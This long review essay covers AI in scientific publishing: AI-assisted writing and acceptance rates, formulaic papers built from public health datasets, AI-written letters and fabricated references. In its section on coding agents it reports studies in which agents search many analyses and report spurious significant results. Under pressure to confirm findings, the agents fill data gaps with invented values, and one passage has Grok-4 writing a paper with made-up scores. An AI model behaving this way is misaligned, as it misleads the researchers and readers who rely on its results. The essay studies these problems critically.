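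Nearly everyone who reviewed the article before publication asked whether it really measured writing quality. Gartenberg and colleagues answer that the traditional measures all get worse with AI use, but several of those measures count much the same things as Flesch, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Thiel adds that the Flesch formula favours an Anglo-American taste for short sentences and common words, so a brilliant paper by a researcher who learned to argue in the German philosophical tradition could score badly.

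The editors' decisions suggest that readability mattered little to them. In the regressions, a paper whose abstract was one standard deviation harder to read was only two or three percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected. The editors mostly turned down the heavily AI-assisted papers for reasons the readability formula does not measure.

People do not necessarily find AI writing harder to read, either. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), by Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, reports a randomised trial using 45 published computer-science conference papers. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, wrote a new abstract for each paper from extracts of its text. The researchers then paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit either the AI's abstract or the original until it was fit to submit. They randomly assigned which version each person received and whether to reveal its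 source. Participants earned $15, or $30 if reviewers accepted their work.

Among participants who did not know the source, the AI abstracts scored 73 out of 100 for readability and the human ones 68. These participants also changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts, on average. But participants with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones, perhaps because they saw faults that the others missed.

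A separate group of 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, then compared each edited abstract with the published one. Three reviewers voted on each edited abstract, and the majority decided whether to accept it. When the people editing did not know the source, reviewers accepted 73.0% of the abstracts that had started as human writing and 70.6% of those that had started as AI writing. When they did know, the figures were 73.6% and 77.3%, respectively. None of these differences is statistically significant.

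This suggests that an AI draft of an abstract, once a person has edited it, is about as good as a human one. The study did not measure the quality of the underlying research, because Hazra and colleagues deliberately used papers that had already passed peer review. The test was also lenient, since reviewers accepted an abstract if they rated it better than the published version, and people with no connection to the research produced such abstracts more than 70% of the time.

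### What gets published

Organization Science has published very little heavily AI-assisted work. Gartenberg and colleagues scored the abstracts of the journal's published articles for AI use, and the vast majority were below 15%, with a few between 15% and 30%. Most of these papers probably went through several rounds of revision over a long period, so articles published in the next few years will be a better test.

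The editors also searched for the papers they had rejected. Of the papers that scored over 70%, 1.9% had since appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those that scored under 15%. None of the heavily AI-assisted papers reached a selective journal, while some of the others did. The editors find it surprising that the AI-heavy papers were the most likely to be published, but 1.9% of 412 papers is only about eight. The search must also have missed many papers, because authors often change a paper's title before they submit it again. Some of these papers were rejected as long ago as 2021, and it is hard to believe that fewer than one in a hundred were published elsewhere.

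Studies of published papers find much less difference. Feng, Lin and colleagues (*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, 2026) analysed 69,209 articles in health informatics, the study of data and computing in medicine. They trained a classifier to tell original abstracts from LLM-rewritten ones, then compared AI-assisted articles with others from the same years. The AI-assisted articles appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. They also cited more references, from a wider range of topics. Articles in both groups received similar numbers of citations over equal periods after publication. Feng and colleagues caution that citations and impact factors measure visibility rather than scientific quality.

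Editors had already removed the weakest papers before Feng and colleagues could count them, so their results don't contradict those of Organization Science. AI-assisted papers that survive peer review may well be as good as any others, even if fewer of them survive. Neither study can show whether an LLM helps the same author publish more good papers or just more papers.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. They counted researchers as AI-assisted writers if words typical of AI writing became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022, and matched them with similar researchers whose writing had not changed. By 2025 the AI-assisted writers were publishing 72% more peer-reviewed articles than their matches, after adjusting for the gap between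 the groups before ChatGPT. Researchers in the sample averaged 0.64 articles in 2022, so the increase amounts to about one extra article every two years.

Articles in the top 5% of journals rose by 81% and articles elsewhere by 71%, whereas a larger percentage rise in minor journals would be expected if AI were helping people to produce weak papers. The average standing of the journals in which AI-assisted writers published improved by about 1%. Their best placement each year improved by 5%, while their worst fell by 3%. People who publish more tend to have a better best placement and a worse worst one by chance alone, so Filimonovic and colleagues repeated the analysis with the number of papers held constant. The improvement in the best placement shrank to 2.8% but remained significant, while the fall in the worst was no longer significant.

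The 72% may be too high. People who publish more have more chances to use a telltale word, so productive researchers could be counted as AI-assisted whether or not AI made them productive. When Filimonovic and colleagues identified AI-assisted writers only from their solo papers, the gain in output fell to 52% and the improvement in average journal standing was no longer significant. The evidence that output rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence that quality improved, but nothing in this study suggests that the typical published paper got worse.

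### Feedback from AI on unfinished papers

Authors can also write a paper themselves and use an LLM to critique it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest randomised trial of AI in research, tested this use. The researchers randomly assigned preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024 to two groups. They emailed authors in one group a private link to AI comments on their paper, including a review, suggested titles and a grammar check. Authors in the other group received no email. The researchers then counted how many revised versions each group posted over the next month. They excluded papers that had already been revised before the emails went out, since the comments could not have influenced those revisions, which left 31,020 papers.

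Authors who were sent comments by email posted 0.044 revisions per paper, and the others posted 0.039. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about one in every 200 papers gained a revision because of the email, or roughly 75 papers in all. The figure includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger.

The gains were concentrated among authors with fewer advantages. Revisions rose by about 20% when all the contacted authors worked in countries where English is not an official language, by 20% among authors with less-cited work and by 19% among early-career authors. The effects on their more advantaged counterparts were small and not statistically significant. Wang et al. think AI comments help most when authors have few colleagues to ask, which seems a reasonable guess.

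Nobody judged whether the revised papers were better than the originals. The researchers compared the versions and found only hints that authors in the treated group had made more substantive changes. The control group received no email, so some authors may have revised simply because a message reminded them of the paper. The trial used a 2024 LLM, and today's models would presumably give better comments. The trial shows that free AI criticism gets a few more people to revise their papers, mostly those with the least access to other criticism.

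### Authors who write in a second language

The strongest case for AI-assisted writing concerns researchers who have to publish in a language that isn't their own. According to *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025), they have traditionally had to pay for professional editing or spend time at English-speaking institutions, and they still risk bias from reviewers because of their English. They have good reason to welcome LLMs, and *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) states its main finding in its title. Among the articles that Feng and colleagues studied, the AI-assisted ones differed most from the rest in having a larger share of first authors who worked outside English-speaking countries.

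Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is not removing the disadvantage faced by researchers in non-English-speaking countries. At Organization Science, editors were 32 percentage points more likely to desk-reject a paper if all its authors worked in such countries, even after the researchers allowed for AI use and readability. That gap is larger than the one between papers with no AI text and papers written entirely by AI, and using more AI did not narrow it. Among papers that went to reviewers, those with more AI text were rejected more often if at least one author worked in an English-speaking country. For other teams, the amount of AI text made no clear difference.

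The authors' location is a rough guide to their English, and the 32 points could reflect their topics, theories or methods as much as their prose. Thiel, who also writes English as a second language, thinks grammar is only part of the difficulty. Reviewers expect an argument to unfold in a certain order and style, which Thiel regards as a local custom. An LLM can turn a German or Chinese scholar's argument into fluent English without rearranging it in the way these reviewers expect. If Thiel is right, reviewers who once complained about the English will find the argument strange instead.

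The studies of output are more encouraging. In Filimonovic and colleagues' sample, AI-assisted writers in countries whose languages are furthest from English, such as China, Japan and South Korea, published 97% more by 2025, compared with 57% more in English-speaking countries. The average standing of the journals they published in also rose by 2.3%, with no significant change for writers in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar gap in preprints.

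These results are compatible because Organization Science measured the chance that one selective journal would accept a paper, while the other researchers counted how many papers each person produced. If an LLM cuts the time it takes to write a paper in English without changing its chance of acceptance, a researcher who used to finish one paper a year can finish two and publish twice as many. The advantage then comes from submitting more papers, and each submission takes up an editor's time.

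Unequal access could limit the benefit. Feng and colleagues point out that better tools are not equally available, and that researchers at richer institutions could pull further ahead. Journals could also take the benefit away by accident. The editors of Organization Science suggest using detectors to flag papers for closer scrutiny, though not to reject them automatically. Thiel fears that flagging papers this way would reproduce the old barriers, because the people who rely on AI most for their English would attract the most suspicion.

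## Mass-produced papers and errors in content

A paper can report an association that doesn't exist even if it is well written, uses genuine data and contains no arithmetic mistakes. Health journals are publishing many more papers of a type prone to this error, and LLMs make such papers quicker to write. AI also introduces errors that are easier to spot, such as nonsensical figures.

### How to make a paper from a public dataset

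The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the results, and the latest release has over 700 variables. Free software packages fetch the data and prepare it for analysis.

To mass-produce papers, an author picks one exposure, such as vitamin D, and one outcome, such as depression, then runs a standard regression to estimate how depression varies with vitamin D after adjusting for age, sex, smoking and education. If the association is statistically significant, an LLM can write it up. For the next paper, the author changes the exposure or the outcome and keeps the rest. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes how groups can build a matrix of variables and look for significant correlations without a hypothesis. It adds that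 using a respected public dataset gives the paper instant credibility.

Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose an author tests 20 exposures against 15 outcomes, which makes 300 pairs, and only 30 of the associations are real. If the tests detect 80% of the real ones, the author finds 24. About 5% of the other 270 pairs, or 14, will also look significant by chance. The author can write 38 papers, one for each significant result, and more than a third of them will report false associations. Even if none of the associations were real, the author would have about 15 papers.

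Choosing which years to analyse gives the author more chances to find a significant result. The ten NHANES cycles from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 runs of consecutive cycles. Overlapping runs give similar answers, but a borderline result may be significant in one and not in another.

Statisticians demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. This safeguard fails when 28 teams each test one exposure and publish separately, because no single paper appears to need a correction.

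### How many formulaic papers there are

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that link a single factor to a health condition. They found 341 published since January 2014, in 147 journals. The average was four a year up to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October, when the search period ended. The search was narrow because titles had to contain "NHANES" and certain other words. A search for "NHANES" in the medical database PubMed returns 4,926 papers for 2023 and 7,876 for 2024, though many of those are ordinary research.

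Depression was the most common outcome. Twenty-eight papers linked it to factors as varied as blood cadmium, poor dental health and an overactive bladder. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones. With 28 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0005 and the thirteenth smallest below about 0.006. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant after the correction.

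The other 15 associations may still be real, but 13 of the 28 p-values fall between 0.02 and 0.05, which is suspicious. If the associations were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting its own, only about 15% of the significant results, or four of the 28, should fall in that range. The correction may also be too lenient, because it counts only published tests.

The authors also used the data selectively. Of 14 papers on an inflammation index calculated from blood-cell counts, ten analysed only some of the available years. Two of those ten linked the index to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other used data from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available for 1999 to 2020.

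The timing of the NHANES boom weakens it as evidence against LLMs. The number of papers rose about eightfold in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. Something else must have started the rise, perhaps the software packages, paper mills or a template that circulated among researchers. Only 2 of the 25 papers published before 2021 had a corresponding author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 published from then on. LLMs may well have driven part of the later growth, but Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI-written text.

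Some of the same researchers then looked beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets in the title or abstract, and compared the counts with a projection of the 2014–2022 trend. For nine datasets, the number of papers rose well above the projection and the titles became increasingly uniform. Papers mentioning these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the trend predicted.

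| Dataset | Contents | Access | Papers in 2025 compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US death records and other public-health data | Open | 17.4 times |
| TriNetX | Hospital patient records | Institutional licence | 8.0 times |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | Open | 5.6 times |
| FinnGen | Finnish genetic and health data | Application, but summary results are open | 5.5 times |
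| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | Open | 3.2 times |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | Application | 2.9 times |
| NHANES | US health survey | Open | 2.4 times |
| UK Biobank | British genetic and health data | Application, but summary results are open | 2.3 times |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | Credentials | 2.3 times |

The number of papers that mention "genomics", which Spick and colleagues used for comparison, grew 1.4 times. The share of papers using CDC WONDER data with the word "trends" in their titles rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. China's share of papers on the nine datasets rose from 27% to 45%, but most of the growth in TriNetX papers came from the United States, where medical schools produce many of them for conferences.

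The 11,577 excess papers include some sound ones. UK Biobank, for example, has released new data that researchers had good reason to analyse. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish paper mills from individuals who use LLMs to do the same thing. NHANES papers exceeded the trend from 2023, FAERS papers from 2024, and CDC WONDER and TriNetX papers grew fastest in 2025. This staggered timing suggests that people are finding one dataset after another.

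Most of these formulaic papers are merely dull, but those based on the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) could do harm. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, so the database can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A paper that relies on it could lead patients to avoid a safe drug or trust a dangerous one.

### Coding agents that search for results

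A coding agent is an LLM that can open files, write analysis code, run it and revise it with little supervision. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used one by early 2026. An agent can try dozens of analyses in minutes, and a researcher who asked for one may never see the others.

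Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated data in which nothing had any effect, and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would have been significant 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. A person would reach 54% by running 15 independent tests and reporting the best one, and 88% by running about 41. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem, because the results also influenced which tests they ran.

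Asking for something compelling encourages agents to search for it, so these figures don't show what agents do with a precise question. Asher and colleagues (2026) studied how far prompts can push agents into this behaviour. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises that study and a similar one. Explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, but ordinary instructions, or a hint about the preferred direction, changed the results only modestly.

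Miao and colleagues' own experiment gave less reassuring results. They told agents to analyse data rigorously, but gave each one a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state or that it strengthens it. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged, and each agent tended to report one that suited its assigned belief. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to people's attitudes.

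Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question as Miao's study but got a different result. Telling agents that the researcher held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. When Claude Code was explicitly told to seek support for the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The studies most likely disagree because their tasks differed. Miao's agents had to choose one model out of 100, which gives a belief more room to influence the result, while Alizadeh's agents reported many models and then drew a conclusion.

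A reviewer would have trouble catching any of this, because the fault lies in the models that the agent tried and discarded, which the paper leaves out. Miao and colleagues gave people with PhD-level training in statistics summaries of 40 analyses, with about as much detail as a published paper. For 78% of the analyses, at least two of the three raters found no major error. Each run cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes.

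Agents also keep better records than people do, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct p-values. They rerun the agent on many subsets of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis. If it picks that analysis twice as often when the result looks favourable as it does overall, the original p-value should be doubled, for example from 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The method assumes that the researcher gave one prompt and did not intervene. If the researcher reads the results and asks for another attempt, rerunning the agent does not reproduce that part of the search.

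Pressure for a particular answer can also lead agents to make up numbers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on published studies, some of which could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code recognised these cases every time and Codex, OpenAI's agent, 90% of the time. When the prompt pushed the agents to confirm the findings, the figures fell to 70% and 60%, and the agents filled the gaps with plausible values, some taken from the paper they were checking. Across all tasks, however, the same prompt left accuracy stable or improved it.

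### Letters to the editor

Journals publish short letters commenting on their papers. In 2025, the physician-scientist Carlos Chaccour and the statistician Matthew Rudd published a malaria trial in the New England Journal of Medicine. Two days later, an editor forwarded them a well-written letter raising "robust objections". Its author had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025. Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025) describes how this led them to investigate.

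Chaccour, Rudd and their co-authors collected the records of more than 730,000 letters published between 2005 and September 2025. In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues report that the yearly number of letters peaked in 2013, 2020 and 2023. They attribute the first peak to a change in how the database indexed letters, and link the second to the pandemic and the third to generative AI. From 2023 to 2025, newly prolific writers made up 3% of active authors but produced 22% of the letters, spread over 1,930 journals, according to the website Journal Metrics. On average, they each wrote about nine times as many letters as other authors.

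Chaccour and colleagues chose these writers because their output had grown unusually fast, so the group was bound to show a sharp rise. A fairer test would be whether earlier three-year periods produced newcomers on the same scale. But the researchers also measured how unequally letters were distributed among all authors, a method that doesn't depend on selecting a group, and found that inequality increased sharply from 2023. They inferred the role of AI from the timing and did not test the text of the letters.

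Letters are an easy route into a famous journal. Maier (2026) notes in *Letter Mills* that The Lancet does not usually send letters for peer review, and that a hiring committee skimming a CV may not distinguish a letter from a study. Nature reviews formal comments on its papers, but asks critics to contact the original authors first. Those authors may therefore spend days answering an objection that an LLM wrote in minutes, before any editor has decided whether it deserves an answer.

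### Leftover chatbot text and AI-generated figures

Some AI errors are obvious to any reader. In 2024, Elsevier's journal Surfaces and Interfaces published a battery paper whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The authors, reviewers, editors and production staff had all missed it. The same year, Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology published a review article with images from the AI generator Midjourney, including a rat with impossibly large genitals and gibberish labels. The authors had disclosed using Midjourney. Frontiers retracted the article within days and said the authors had never addressed a reviewer's concerns about the figures.

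These cases prove that peer review can fail completely, but not how often it does. Readers find them because the phrases are easy to search for and the images are absurd. An author who deletes the chatbot's opening line leaves no such trace, and current image generators make far fewer spelling mistakes.

LLMs can also write a whole paper around invented results. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports an experiment in which Grok-4 produced a machine-learning paper with made-up benchmark scores. GPT-5 refused or redirected every fraudulent request when asked once, but did worse in longer, more realistic exchanges.

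### Paper mills, retractions and publishers' responses

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, according to a count by Nature. Over 8,000 of them came from Hindawi, an open-access publisher owned by Wiley, after paper mills and rings of dishonest reviewers had exploited its special issues. Hindawi announced the first 511 of these retractions in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and had published most of the other papers before LLMs were in wide use. The 2023 record is therefore evidence that peer review could fail badly without LLMs.

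Retractions are also a poor measure of the harm that LLMs have done since. They often come years after publication, and according to a study cited by Suchak and colleagues, journals don't issue corrections for most of the serious problems that people identify. Formulaic papers are especially likely to escape retraction, because each one may be sound when read alone. An editor can retract a paper for fabricated data, but has no obvious grounds for retracting a paper with a correct regression on genuine data just because 27 other teams ran similar ones.

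LLMs have probably changed paper mills most by removing the clues that exposed them. Earlier mills disguised copied text with software that replaced words with synonyms, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". Screening tools search for these "tortured phrases", but Spick and colleagues note that formulaic papers rarely contain them.

Publishers have begun to refuse whole categories of paper. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES without additional research. This rule is easy to apply because an editor doesn't have to judge each paper, but it also excludes good studies that need no other data. Suchak and colleagues prefer dedicated statistical reviewers and a standard rejection letter. *More science friction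 for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) argues that readers also need to recognise formulaic papers.

Spick and colleagues suggest restricting access to the data and requiring researchers to register their analyses in advance. Restrictions alone look unlikely to work, since three of the nine fast-growing datasets already require an application, credentials or a licence. Registration addresses the problem more directly, because it shows how many tests an author planned. But an author can run the analysis first and register it afterwards, and with open data nobody would know. More radically, Spick and colleagues suggest that journals treat any simple association in an open dataset as already available online, and so not worth publishing.

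In August 2026 the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, advised people who summarise that evidence to treat formulaic titles, implausibly large effects and a lack of advance registration as warning signs in published papers.

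## Fabricated references in published papers

A fabricated reference is the easiest AI error to prove, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references than the submissions Cyberpsychology's editors described, but two large audits of biomedical papers found rates that differ by a factor of about twenty.

### How an LLM makes up a reference

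An LLM that answers without searching the web or a database writes references as it writes any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. Because references follow a strict format, a model can learn what one looks like without remembering any particular paper. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes how models combine real author names, plausible titles and well-known venues. For example, a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. Xu's team searched the main databases and found no such article.

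Models cite famous papers most reliably, since those papers are cited many times in their training data. Xu and colleagues had 13 models write about 330,000 references on computer-science topics. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were false, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, partly because most of the models' training text predates 2025. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models, and all of them made up more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. Models also make up more references on obscure subjects. In an earlier study that Naser describes, GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

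Many false references are real ones with altered details. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found 30 false references in papers on computing education. Thirteen were complete inventions, and the other 17 had the title of a real paper with some or all of the authors wrong. One of these gave the correct title, conference and identifier of a 2023 paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who did not write it.

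A reader can usually find the paper behind a corrupted reference, and it may well support the claim, although the wrong people get the credit. An invented paper gives the claim no support. Corruption seems to be much more common. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 references that the chatbot gave when asked about 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines. It judged only 7% to be fabricated, but found just 49% correct in every detail. People also get details wrong, so a faulty page number or a missing author is poor evidence of AI use.

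### How often current models do it

In one of the first careful tests, Walters and Wilder (2023) found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Models have become much more capable since, but their references have not improved steadily. The table's figures for GPT-5.5 come from *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026).

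| Model | False or untraceable references | Web search | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | On in half the runs | Xu and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | On in half the runs | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 51% | On in half the runs | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | On in half the runs | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | Off | Naser |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29% | Off | Naser |
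| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | Off | Naser |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 12% | Off | Mobini and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 7% | Off | Mobini and colleagues |

DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate was twice as high in one test as in the other, so these rates depend on the test as well as the model. Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references on each of 40 subjects, which pushes a model to keep producing references after it runs out of real ones. The GPT-5 models in Naser's test gave about half as many references as most of the others, which may be why a larger share were correct. Newer models are not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 made up more references than Haiku 3.5 (49%).

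Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 (OpenAI has since released GPT-6) for 20 references to suit each of 1,000 published papers. The share of references they could verify rose from 78% to 85% when the model used more computation to reason before answering. The table leaves out references that possibly matched a real paper, and some of the untraceable ones may also be real. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had models fill in missing citations in existing papers, then checked a sample of 100 titles from GPT-5.1 that matched nothing in a large database. About a fifth were real works with accurate titles.

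Xu and colleagues found that letting a model search the web did not consistently reduce fabricated references, even though the model can copy a reference from a page it has just found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers ten systems with web search and reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses these systems cited had probably never existed. The rate was 4.8% for models that run a quick search and 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Rao and colleagues suspect that the agents blend pieces of the pages they have read into new addresses. When they gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. They counted only web addresses, so their figures don't measure errors in authors or titles.

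Specialised tools may fabricate fewer references. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* is a small comparison on one surgical condition. It found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published studies, were real, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were made up.

### Two audits of published papers

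Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit that The Lancet published as a research letter in May 2026. According to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), an article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, the team collected 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. Where a reference had an identifier, a number that leads to a paper's database record, their software compared the reference with that record. If the two disagreed, it searched four databases for the cited title. The team counted the reference as a simple error if the title turned up and as a fabrication if it didn't.

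They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The system's precision was 91%, so up to about 9% of the references it flagged may be real.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references, without trying to identify individual fabrications. The team includes several researchers who worked with Kusumegi on preprints. Two large databases contained 95.1% of the references. The team then used an LLM to remove items that were not academic works, such as web pages, repaired garbled titles and searched again, finally trying Google Scholar. About 1% still matched nothing.

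Most of those are not fabrications. Databases have gaps and authors make typing mistakes, so some titles matched nothing before LLMs existed. But the share of such titles was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and Zhao and colleagues attribute only the rise to LLMs:

estimated fabrication rate = share of unmatched titles now − share before LLMs

By August 2025 this rate was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (a large archive of published biomedical papers), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

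| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, 2020 to August 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million with identifiers | 111 million |
| What counts as fabricated | A mismatched reference whose title is in no database | The rise in unmatched titles since before LLMs |
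| Total | 4,046 over the whole period | 146,932 in 2025 |
| Rate in PubMed Central | About 0.013% of references at the end of 2025 | 0.27% in August 2025 |

The 0.013% is a rough calculation from the 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers that Topaz's team reported for the end of 2025, assuming about 39 checked references per paper.

### Why the two counts differ

Topaz's audit probably misses most fabrications because it leaves out references without identifiers. Publishers often add identifiers with software that looks up the cited paper in a database. The software finds nothing for a paper that doesn't exist, so a fabricated reference is less likely than a real one to have an identifier. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications the system had missed.

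Zhao's method can also overcount, because anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022 adds to the total. For example, databases may not yet contain some of the newest papers, which authors in 2025 were more likely to cite than authors in 2021. The search on Google Scholar should catch many of these. The rate was higher in the branches of arXiv where authors used LLMs more (a correlation of 0.44) and in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing. A gap in the databases would not obviously produce either pattern.

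Topaz's figure is best treated as a minimum and Zhao's as an estimate of the total. Zhao's is probably much nearer the truth, but it can't be used to identify which references are false. An analysis by Nature also supports a large total. Nature concluded that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

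Both audits show the sharpest rise starting in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Topaz and colleagues think the delay reflects the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper. But the rise came at the same time on arXiv, where papers appear without peer review, so publishing delays can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began using LLMs to find references, as well as to write, when the tools gained web search. If so, the tools could have put more false references into papers even while making fewer mistakes per reference, because many more authors relied on them for references.

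### Who cites papers that do not exist

Most affected papers contain very few false references. In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that in PubMed Central, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. This pattern is more likely to come from many ordinary authors accepting a few LLM suggestions without checking them than from paper mills or careless mass production, which would leave more papers with long lists of fakes.

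One exception is a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, which had 18 false references, attributed to real urologists, among the 30 that Topaz's team checked. The team also found 11 papers in a single surgical journal that shared two authors and contained 15 false references in total, on subjects ranging from gene editing to gut bacteria. The team considers this pattern consistent with a paper mill.

Authors who cite non-existent papers tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues compared them with authors who posted in the same field at the same time. On arXiv, last authors on papers with false references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023, and a third had published none. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. By 2025 these authors had nearly caught up in annual output, which fits Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that people who adopt LLMs produce more preprints. Papers by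 one author or a small team also had more false references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

Moderation and peer review remove some of these references. Zhao and colleagues found that the fabrication rate in 30,981 papers rejected by arXiv's moderators was 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 79% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got through. Peer review seems to remove an even smaller share. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of those references were still present. Some may be real works missing from the databases, which nobody had reason to remove, so the true survival rate of fabricated references could be lower.

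A journal's prestige gives little protection against fabricated references. Journals in the top tenth for impact had the lowest rates and those in the bottom tenth had the highest, but rates in the rest ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

Reviewers have little chance of spotting one false reference among 40 genuine ones. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 77% of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Among authors, 42% admitted copying reference entries into their papers without checking them.

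### Conference papers

Researchers have checked computer-science conference papers for fabricated references more closely than journal papers. These conferences review full papers, as journals do, and all their papers are public, so a team can verify suspicious references by hand.

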